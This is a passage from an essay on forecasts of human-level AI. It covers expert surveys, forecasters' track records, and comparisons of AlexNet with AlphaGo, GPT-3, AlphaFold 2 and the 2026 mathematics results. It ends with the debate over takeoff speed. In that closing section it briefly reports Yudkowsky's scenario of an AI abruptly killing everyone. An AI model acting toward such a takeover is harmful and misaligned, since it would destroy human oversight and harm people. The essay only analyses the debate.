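Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) reports a poll taken at a conference in January 2011. Thirty-five people answered, about 41% of those present. They estimated when a machine would be able to "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including ones that need creativity or common sense. The median date was 2050, but the answers ran from 2030 to 3050, and two people thought it would never happen. They also gave IBM's Watson a 64.5% chance of winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month, which it did. Sandberg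 and Bostrom called their poll informal and its respondents self-selected. In a blog post that April, Sandberg wrote that the people who answer such surveys seem to think about the subject in much the same way.

Forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on who is surveyed. In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 123 people voted on the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence; 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". In AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*, which covers 60 attendees of a 2011 AGI conference, nearly half expected AGI before 2030. Both groups answered before AlexNet, and the gap between them is much larger than any change the ImageNet result could plausibly have caused.

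### The survey that began a month after AlexNet

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. The median answer was 2040 both overall and among people who had attended AGI conferences, 2048 among participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 among both Greek AI researchers and the 100 most-cited authors in the field.

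The closest comparison across 2012 is between the two AGI audiences, whose median forecast was 2040 in both March 2009 and December 2012. The comparison is weak because the first group had 21 people and the second 72, and the first forecast was for passing a Turing test while the second was for doing most jobs. Two months after the breakthrough may also have been too soon for people outside computer vision to have absorbed it.

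Answers to another of the survey's questions suggest that they hadn't. Respondents could tick any number of research approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science came first, with 48%. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which AlexNet had just combined, got 40%, 37% and 36%. Nobody had asked the same question earlier, so the 40% for neural networks might already have been a rise. But the approaches people ticked had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave, so even those who ticked neural networks apparently did not expect human-level AI any sooner.

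Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 came from AGI conferences and were likely to expect human-level AI soon. The objection is fair, and it applies more strongly to the polls before 2012, which had no comparable group of leading experts.

### The large surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

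Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest surveys. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people (21%) answered. The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, or by 2061. That is two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's date, even though the respondents had seen deep learning's success most closely.

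The later date doesn't show that AlexNet made researchers more pessimistic. Doing every task better than people is a much higher bar than doing most jobs as well as a typical person, and few of the respondents came from the AGI conferences, whose attendees had pulled the earlier date forward. The median respondent had also been in the field for only six years, so roughly half had started around 2010 or later and may not have had a forecast before AlexNet.

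Two-thirds of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their career, which began around 2013 for a typical respondent, and only 10% said the first half. This may reflect deep learning, or researchers may tend to see recent progress as faster, since most respondents also chose the second half in 2022 and 2023.

Forecasts hardly changed in the next surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey conducted in late 2019 and published in 2022, gave 2060 as the date for human-level AI. It also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016, which is the best way to measure a change of mind. Their forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Nobody surveyed the same people before and after the 2012 breakthrough.

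*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives 2060 as the forecast date for human-level AI in the summer 2022 survey, only one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. In October 2023, the same question produced a date of 2047. The 2023 survey included researchers who had published in six venues instead of two, but those from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change. The forecast date by which machines could do every occupation also became earlier, moving from 2164 to 2116.

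ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for this change in forecasts, though the surveys don't prove it. It might have changed people's forecasts when AlexNet did not because it could do more kinds of task. AlexNet only recognised images, and someone who already expected machines to recognise photographs well before 2040 had little reason to bring forward their forecast for everything else. ChatGPT could write, translate, code and answer questions, so it was more relevant to a survey question about every task.

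### Why the dates don't form a series

Side by side, the surveys look like a record of changing opinion:

| Date of survey | Who answered | Response rate | What had to exist | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | unknown | AI that passes a Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| January 2011 | 35 people at a machine intelligence conference | about 41% | AI that can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 | 39 |
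| November 2012 to May 2013 | 170 people from four groups | 31% | AI that does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | 27 |
| May to June 2016 | 352 machine learning authors | 21% | AI that does every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | 45 |
| Late 2019 | 524 machine learning authors | 20% | AI that does every or almost every task people can do | 2060 | 41 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 machine learning authors | 17% | as in 2016 | 2060 | 38 |
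| October 2023 | 2,778 AI authors | 15% | as in 2016 | 2047 | 24 |

Only the rows for 2016, 2022 and 2023 are based on nearly the same question, put to nearly the same kind of people. A trend line through all seven rows would mostly reflect differences in who was asked and what they were asked.

The way a question is asked can move the answer by decades. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though the two should come at about the same time, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The people asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made the difficulties more vivid, but the researchers don't know what accounts for the gap.

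The wording of the question also affects the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same probability curve, but in 2023 the 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second.

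The surveys also combined answers differently. The early polls took the median of everyone's 50% dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average crossed 50%. People who expect a very long wait can make that year later, but the median stays the same whether the latest answer is 2100 or 5000. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median was 2040, but the mean of the same answers was 2081.

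Forecasts also vary with respondents' backgrounds. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia predicted human-level AI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America predicted it in 74. Differences this large would hide even a fairly large effect of the 2012 result. The 2023 shift is easier to believe because the researchers kept the wording and method the same.

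### Legg, Hinton and Hanson

Comparing the same person's forecasts from before and after 2012 avoids the problem of changing samples. DeepMind's Shane Legg is the best example. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, with 2025 as the likeliest year and 2028 as the average. He described the forecast as a lognormal curve, which is skewed towards later dates, and this puts the even-odds date at about 2027. In November 2026 he put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

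Legg's date for AGI has barely changed in fifteen years, but holding to it took more confidence in late 2026 than in 2011. His 2011 curve gave AGI about a 57% chance of arriving before 2028. By late 2026, about half of the curve's probability lay in years that had already passed. Someone who had learned nothing since 2011 except that AGI had not yet arrived would have given it only about a 15% chance of arriving in the remaining thirteen months. Legg must therefore have given a lot of weight to the progress made since 2011, though "minimal AGI" may also be a lower bar than what he had in mind then. AlexNet gave him no reason to move the date, because he already expected this sort of progress from growing computing power and data.

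Hinton seems not to have predicted when human-level AI would arrive before 2012. When he left Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer thought so. If he remembers correctly, winning the ImageNet challenge did not convince him that human-level AI was close, and he changed his mind much later. He was bolder about image recognition, saying in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better at the job within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this among the forecasts that missed.

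Robin Hanson, an economist long sceptical of early dates, used a different method. In August 2012 he estimated that the parts of AI he knew best had come 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in twenty years, a pace at which the whole distance would take two to four centuries. He repeated that estimate in a 2016 book, so four years of deep learning had not changed his mind either.

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers nearly the same question in 2023: how much of the distance to human-level performance had their own area covered since they joined it? The median answer implied that the area would reach human level in 19 years. This method assumes that progress continues at the same pace, so its forecasts are reliable only if the past period is representative. Hanson's estimates were based on the twenty years just before neural networks became the dominant approach in computer vision.

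### The record of past forecasts

Forecasts of human-level AI have a poor reputation, partly because of work by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. In 2012 they examined 95 predictions, going back to the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. Müller and Bostrom cite this line of research for the view that people tend to say "in 25 years or so" no matter what year they make the prediction.

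The surveys only loosely fit the pattern of human-level AI always being 25 years away. Their medians range from 24 to 45 years ahead. Between 2022 and 2023 the median date moved 13 years earlier, whereas a constant 25-year forecast would have moved it one year later.

Few of the old forecasts can be checked yet. In about 1972, Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 computer scientists, and 17% chose 20 years for human-level AI, which was clearly too soon. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that most chose 50 years or more. Respondents to the 2009 poll gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2020, and respondents to Müller and Bostrom's poll gave a 10% chance by 2022. Both dates passed without human-level AI, which was the likely outcome under either forecast.

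Narrower forecasts are easier to check, and recently most have predicted slower progress than occurred. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but chatbots could do so by 2023. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel some 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems, but it already produces such theorems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best program would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, an OpenAI model solved 33% of one batch of them.

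*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The optimists look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger, which has counted four of its five settled forecasts as misses. But it selects the most prominent predictions and counts an event as a miss even if it happens only a few months after the deadline. Todd found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months.

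### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts now range from "already here" to the second half of the century. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither defined the term. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). He means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which most people would not claim current models have.

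The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, sharply shortened its timelines in November. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, even the group's most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. The forecasters calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

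A broader panel is much more cautious. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance of arriving by 2050. For superforecasters, the corresponding even-odds date was 2047. Including the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century moves the experts' even-odds date to somewhere in the late 2050s. The survey also set a high bar for AGI, requiring a system to beat nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. Most of the panel had to agree that the system met this standard.

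Other methods give earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, found in early 2026 that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s. Forecasts from surveys, markets and models had all moved earlier over five years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues take the agreement between independent methods as a sign that the shift is real. The methods may be less independent than that suggests, because forecasters watch the same few AI systems and read one another's forecasts. The latest large survey of AI researchers in the report was still the one from October 2023.

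The spring panel's short-term forecasts were already going out of date during the survey. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, succeeding four times out of five. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could complete tasks of 3.1 hours. The panel could still be right about 2050. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. The two groups disagreed less about the next year's test scores than about how much a system with those scores could do in the world.

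## How does 2012 compare with AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2?

AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 surprised people in much the way AlexNet had. AlphaGo beat professional Go players in 2015 and 2016, the language model GPT-3 came out in 2020, and AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins later that year. In each case a forerunner was already public, and the size of the jump depends heavily on how one measures it. AlexNet was unusually cheap. Two students and their supervisor made it with two gaming graphics cards, whereas the later results came from well-funded companies. The newest case came in 2026, when an OpenAI model made progress on hundreds of mathematics problems at once after more than a year of rapidly rising test scores.

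Training computation in the table is a multiple of AlexNet's, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

| Result | Distance from the earlier trend | Forecasts beforehand | Earlier effort | Training computation | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 to 6 years ahead | no known forecast of the score | six teams in the contest, one with a deep network | 1 | much faster for at least five years |
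| AlphaGo, 2015–2016 | 3 to 5 years ahead on one scale, hardly any on another | from "within five years" to "a decade or more" | mostly very small teams | about 800 | much faster for two years |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 1 or 2 years ahead in predicting text; no trend for learning from examples | scaling laws predicted the loss, but not the abilities | many researchers, few very large models | nearly 700,000 | rapid, with much larger budgets |
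| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | about 1 year ahead of the 2016–2018 pace, far ahead of the pace before that | breakthrough likely by 2031 | about 100 groups, mostly academic | about 6,000 | little room left on the original task |
| Mathematics, 2026 | no long record of open problems solved by AI | low odds in 2022, rising test scores from 2025 | heavy investment by several companies | not public | several famous problems solved within two months |

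AlexNet's row collects figures from the earlier sections. The others need more explanation, especially where a single number hides a disagreement.

### AlphaGo and the Go ratings

Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which played out thousands of random games from the current position and favoured the moves that won most often. DeepMind kept the search but added two kinds of neural network. A policy network, trained first on human games and then on games against itself, suggested promising moves, and a value network estimated who was winning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al.) reported that the networks played about as well as the best earlier programs even without search. The full program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five formal games in October 2015. An improved version beat Lee Sedol,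 one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in March 2016.

Elo ratings put players and programs on one scale. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to advance fairly gradually, estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year before AlphaGo. He also put the strongest later version about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. The next table applies those two estimates to ratings listed in *AlphaZero paper published in journal*, a discussion on a Go forum. The hardware figures come from DeepMind (2017). TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

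| Program | Date | Rating | Chips used while playing | Years ahead of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best program of 2012 | 2012 | about 2,000 | – | 0 |
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | 3 |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | 5 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | 10 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | 11 |

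The best human players were rated about 3,600. Nearly two-thirds of the total gain came after the Fan Hui match, when programs were improving by about 1,000 points a year. AlphaGo resembles AlexNet in this respect, since AlexNet's successors also moved further from the old trend than AlexNet did. Christiano's own guess was that the final version was about ten years ahead. His guess allows for the fact that some of the lead came from faster hardware, and that ratings based on a program's games against its own earlier versions tend to exaggerate differences.

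Measured by handicap stones, however, AlphaGo was hardly a jump at all. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* charts public games between people and leading programs, and measures strength by the head start a stronger player gives a weaker one. In 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, won two of three games against trainee professionals who each gave it 11 stones. By 2012 the best programs were at about 5 dan, roughly ten grades higher than Handtalk. The chart treats a top professional as 9 dan, so AlphaGo needed about four more grades in four years to match Lee Sedol, and programs had recently been gaining about one grade a year.

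Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI may advance very abruptly, suspected that someone had picked stones as the measure afterwards to make AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano replied that the trend chart he was using dated from 2014. But Yudkowsky had a point about the scale, because the conversion counts each professional grade as only a third of a stone, which makes the gaps between top players look small. The Elo figures seem a better guide to how surprising the wins were, since they measure the chance of winning.

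### What forecasters said about Go

Silver and colleagues wrote in their abstract that beating a professional at Go had been thought to be "at least a decade away". Some people had made similar predictions. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had said about ten years, and Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate.

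Others expected superhuman Go sooner. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, collected several examples in a 2016 post about AlphaGo. In early 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, how long it would take, and Bowling said five years at most. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the existing trend and predicted 2015, one year too early. Brundage knew of no careful survey of experts, so the ten-year figure comes from the people journalists happened to ask.

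Numerical forecasts also exist for AlphaGo, unlike for 2012. Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015), a question on a public forecasting site, opened in December 2015. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui by then, but DeepMind had not announced it. The typical forecast was about 30% before the announcement in January and about 90% afterwards. It isn't clear how surprised the forecasters were. The question covered only one year, so someone who expected a win in 2017 would also have given a low number. But DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had already hinted at a breakthrough, which should have raised the forecasts.

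Before the Lee Sedol match, two public forecasting sites gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. Yudkowsky later remembered the best forecasters giving it 20%. He may have been thinking of a smaller group, because both sites were open to people without strong records.

### Was it hardware, or attention?

In his post, Brundage argued that AlphaGo was somewhat less impressive after accounting for hardware, data and effort. DeepMind had tested the program on different numbers of chips. With 48 ordinary processors and one GPU, it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, which used slightly fewer processors and no GPU. With 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, it was hundreds of points stronger. AlphaGo's team had 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's rival program had one or two. Part of the improvement was also already under way, since rival programs were getting better quickly. A new version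 of Zen, one of the strongest, briefly reached 7 dan on a Go server in January 2016, reportedly because it now used neural networks. Facebook's program, which combined neural networks with tree search, had gained two or three grades in a few months.

This argument is strong for the version that beat Fan Hui but weaker for later versions. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, running on four TPUs, beat the Lee Sedol version by 100 games to none after three days of training. The improved method therefore didn't need enormous hardware during play. Training was still expensive. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million in computation, including earlier experiments. Hernandez and Brown found that a year later, a successor needed only about an eighth as much computation to reach the same level.

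Christiano thinks the real discontinuity was in how much attention Go programs received. Very few people had been paid to improve them, so a large company could make a lot of progress quickly just by trying. Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite lesson, that steady progress in the underlying techniques does not guarantee steady progress in what they can do together. In a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he says that AlphaGo contained only a little new technology compared with earlier AI but still broke the trend in Go.

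The two claims are compatible. The money explains why AlphaGo was so far ahead of its rivals, and it could suddenly achieve so much because suitable neural networks and cheap chips had become available. A large team in 2005 would have had neither, and from about 2000 to 2006 Go programs gained little even from faster processors. But if Facebook and other companies had started when DeepMind did, the same progress would probably have appeared as several smaller steps by different programs. People who had followed Go would have seen a longer climb in any case, since AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts the time from beginner to superhuman play at more than 30 years.

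### GPT-3: the loss and the abilities

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, released the year before.

Researchers score these predictions by their loss, which is low when a model has given a high probability to the word that actually comes next. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had shown in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls along a smooth curve as computation grows. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, fitted such a curve:

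L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here L is the loss and C is the training computation, measured in days at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten times as much computation cuts the loss by roughly 10%, since 10^(−0.048) is about 0.9. GPT-3's loss was close to the curve, so anyone who knew its training computation and extrapolated from earlier models could have predicted its loss quite well.

The surprise was what GPT-3 could do at that loss. Earlier language models usually needed further training for each new task, but GPT-3 could often do one correctly given just a description and a few examples in its input text. Some of these abilities appeared abruptly as the models grew. The second-largest version, with 13 billion weights, got about half of two-digit additions right and less than a tenth of three-digit ones. The largest got essentially all of the two-digit additions right and about 80% of the three-digit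 ones.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, covers the argument over which of these measures counts. The forecaster Matthew Barnett plotted language models' scores on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, and found that the GPT models mostly continued the existing trend. He thought GPT-3 had arrived perhaps one or two years early. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with that score, and that nobody could have known in advance that a model would be useful at one particular loss and a toy at a slightly higher one. He also objected to treating the trend as an explanation, because trends continue only when someone finds the next thing that works.

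Yudkowsky agreed with Branwen and asked what it means to expect gradual progress if the smooth curves have no known connection to the abilities people care about. Christiano replied that he was happy to predict those abilities too, measured by money earned, jobs done or any test Yudkowsky liked, and that he saw no competing predictions. Barnett added that researchers do study the connection. A Google team had found that people's ratings of how sensible a chatbot was rose almost in a straight line as its loss fell.

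Part of the abruptness comes from the scoring. A five-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, and the digits are independent, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent leaps arise this way. Forecasters can track the accuracy of individual digits instead, but this helps less in predicting when a model will be useful or dangerous, since an answer with four correct digits out of five is usually useless.

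The evidence from 2020 supports both Barnett's claim that the loss was predictable and Branwen's that predicting the loss was not enough to predict what the model could do. No one seems to have published a forecast that a model of about GPT-3's size would learn tasks from examples. This was less of a problem with ImageNet, because the top-5 error measured the ability that people were interested in.

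People also reacted more slowly to GPT-3 than to AlexNet. Some early readers found the GPT-3 paper disappointing, and the general public paid little attention to language models until ChatGPT came out two and a half years later. By then, companies had trained several models larger than GPT-3.

### AlphaFold 2 and the protein contests

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out the shape in a laboratory can take years. Since 1994 the organisers of a contest called CASP have tested predictions every two years, using proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of four percentages:

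GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the share of amino acids that a prediction places within one ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of the right position, P₂ is the share within two ångströms, and so on. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as accurate as a structure determined by experiment.

In the hardest category, where programs have no similar known protein to copy from, the best team's median score was about 40 in 2016, after a decade with no lasting improvement. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. Across all categories, AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4.

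AlphaFold 2's lead over the trend depends on whether the trend includes the first AlphaFold. At the 2016–2018 pace of about nine or ten points a year, the 28 points gained by 2020 would have taken three years instead of two, which puts AlphaFold 2 only one year ahead. A trend based only on the contests before 2018 would have been almost flat and would never have reached AlphaFold 2's score. AlexNet's lead similarly depends on whether the trend includes ImageNet's 2011 winner, but to a lesser degree.

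Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who works on the same problem, reacted much more strongly to AlphaFold 2 than to the first AlphaFold, even though he had taken the first as a serious warning. In a blog post after the 2018 contest, subtitled *What just happened?*, he judged that the first AlphaFold had made about two contests' worth of progress in one. He also asked why a company new to the subject had overtaken academic groups and the drug industry. In 2020 he told the journal Nature that the core problem had arguably been solved, that he expected many people to leave the field, and that the result was among the most significant scientific results of his lifetime.

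Metaculus forecasters had also expected a breakthrough in protein structure prediction. From early 2019 they gave more than an 80% chance of one by 2031, so the result itself was not a great surprise to them, though its date was. AlphaFold 2 did not quite meet the question's strict criteria, which also shows how hard it is to define a breakthrough in advance.

Lack of attention is a weaker explanation for AlphaFold 2 than for AlphaGo. Around 100 groups entered each contest, and drug companies had an obvious reason to care about the results. But most groups were small, and few could put a large team of machine learning engineers on the problem for years. Computation doesn't explain much of the gap. DeepMind said its training hardware was roughly equivalent to 100 to 200 GPUs running for a few weeks, which a drug company could easily have afforded. The network's design seems to have mattered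 more, and in that respect AlphaFold 2 is the closest of the three to AlexNet.

AlexNet left more room for measurable improvement than AlphaFold 2 did. It still got one photograph in six wrong, and its successors improved on that for years. AlphaFold 2 already scored near the top of the scale, so researchers turned to related tasks, such as predicting how several proteins fit together, and to using the predictions. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

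### The mathematics results of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven of them. According to the Xena Project's count, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

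This was very fast compared with forecasts from a few years earlier. In early 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky found something to bet on: whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Even Yudkowsky, who expected sudden jumps, had thought this one unlikely. Olympiad problems are also much easier than open research questions.

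People watching the tests from 2025 onwards had far more warning. FrontierMath, run by Epoch AI, is a set of very hard maths problems with checkable answers. The best score on its hardest part, Tier 4, was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025 and 31% in January 2026. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version by September 2026. A forecaster in January who drew a straight line through the first two scores would have expected about 65% by September. An S-shaped (logistic) curve, which suits percentages better, would have given about 89%. Both forecasts were too low, but from either one the forecaster could have seen that the test was nearly finished.

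FrontierMath could not show how many unsolved problems a model would solve. The people who set its questions already know the answers, and once programs score almost 100% on a test, it can no longer show how much better the next model is. GPT-3 had presented the same problem, but it was milder here because there were also a few direct signs. In January 2026, AI tools needed very little human help to solve one of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The jump from single problems to hundreds in one day was much harder to foresee, and OpenAI made it look more abrupt by publishing everything together.

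Young mathematicians had noticed before the release. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and almost all of them answered before 6 October. People who were worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. Still, there is no similar evidence for 2012, because nobody asked vision researchers about their expectations until the contest was over.

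It is too early to say whether progress has sped up since, though the first two months were remarkable. On 18 October, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November, AI-written proofs settled VP ≠ VNP, a central question about the limits of computation open since the late 1970s, and the Riemann hypothesis was also proved with AI.

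### Where AlexNet is unusual

All five announcements came after a public forerunner that used much the same approach. AlexNet followed the speech networks and the Swiss group's contest wins, AlphaGo followed Facebook's Go program by only a few months, GPT-3 followed GPT-2, AlphaFold 2 followed the first AlphaFold, and the October mathematics announcement followed a year of test scores and a few solved problems. These forerunners made it much easier to predict what was coming than when. The steps also looked more abrupt because outsiders saw only the finished versions. Krizhevsky improved AlexNet in private for a year, and AlphaGo gained almost 600 points in the five months between two matches.

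These cases are a poor sample for judging how often AI improves suddenly, because people remember them for being surprising. Chess programs improved for decades without a comparable shock from deep learning, and lists like this one usually leave them out.

Of the four, AlexNet gives the clearest evidence that a better method can produce a jump without better resources. DeepMind had a far larger team than other Go programmers, and OpenAI trained a model ten times the size of any similar one, so their rivals could reasonably say they had been outspent. The teams that lost to AlexNet had the same training images and could have bought two graphics cards like the ones it used.

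AlexNet also changed its own field the most. Within two years, almost every ImageNet team had dropped its old methods. Labs competing with GPT-3 were already training the same kind of network and mainly had to make theirs bigger, and few researchers worked on computer Go, so AlphaGo could change the methods of only a few. Protein specialists did change course, but many of them adopted or adapted AlphaFold 2 itself, because it had largely solved the main problem it addressed. AlexNet gave vision researchers a new method while most of their problem was still unsolved.

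## What does 2012 say about whether advanced AI will arrive suddenly?

The 2012 breakthrough is weak evidence about whether advanced AI will arrive suddenly, because both sides can explain it. Those who expect gradual change can point to speech recognition and traffic signs, where neural networks were already winning more than a year earlier. Those who expect sudden change can reply that hardly anyone in computer vision acted on those results, and that the old trend was a poor guide to progress after AlexNet won. Very large jumps are uncommon in the history of technology but account for a disproportionate share of its progress. Figures OpenAI published in November 2026 look like another change of slope, and researchers already disagree about its cause.

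### The takeoff debate

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about what would happen once AI could improve its own design. Yudkowsky thought one project's AI might go from modest ability to far beyond human ability within weeks or less. Hanson expected many teams to make many small improvements and to copy and trade with one another, so no single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

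Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* made the disagreement testable by predicting that world economic output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes 19% annual growth, and doubling in one year takes 100%. So the "slow takeoff" Christiano expected would still be far faster than any growth the world economy has had. He gave a fast takeoff about a 30% chance.

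In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted the test and predicted the opposite result. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone.

Christiano argues mainly that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world almost as much. AlexNet is not a test of the economic part of this argument, because its effect on world output was too small to see. People in the debate cite it as an example of how a new method arrives.

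### Two curves that cross

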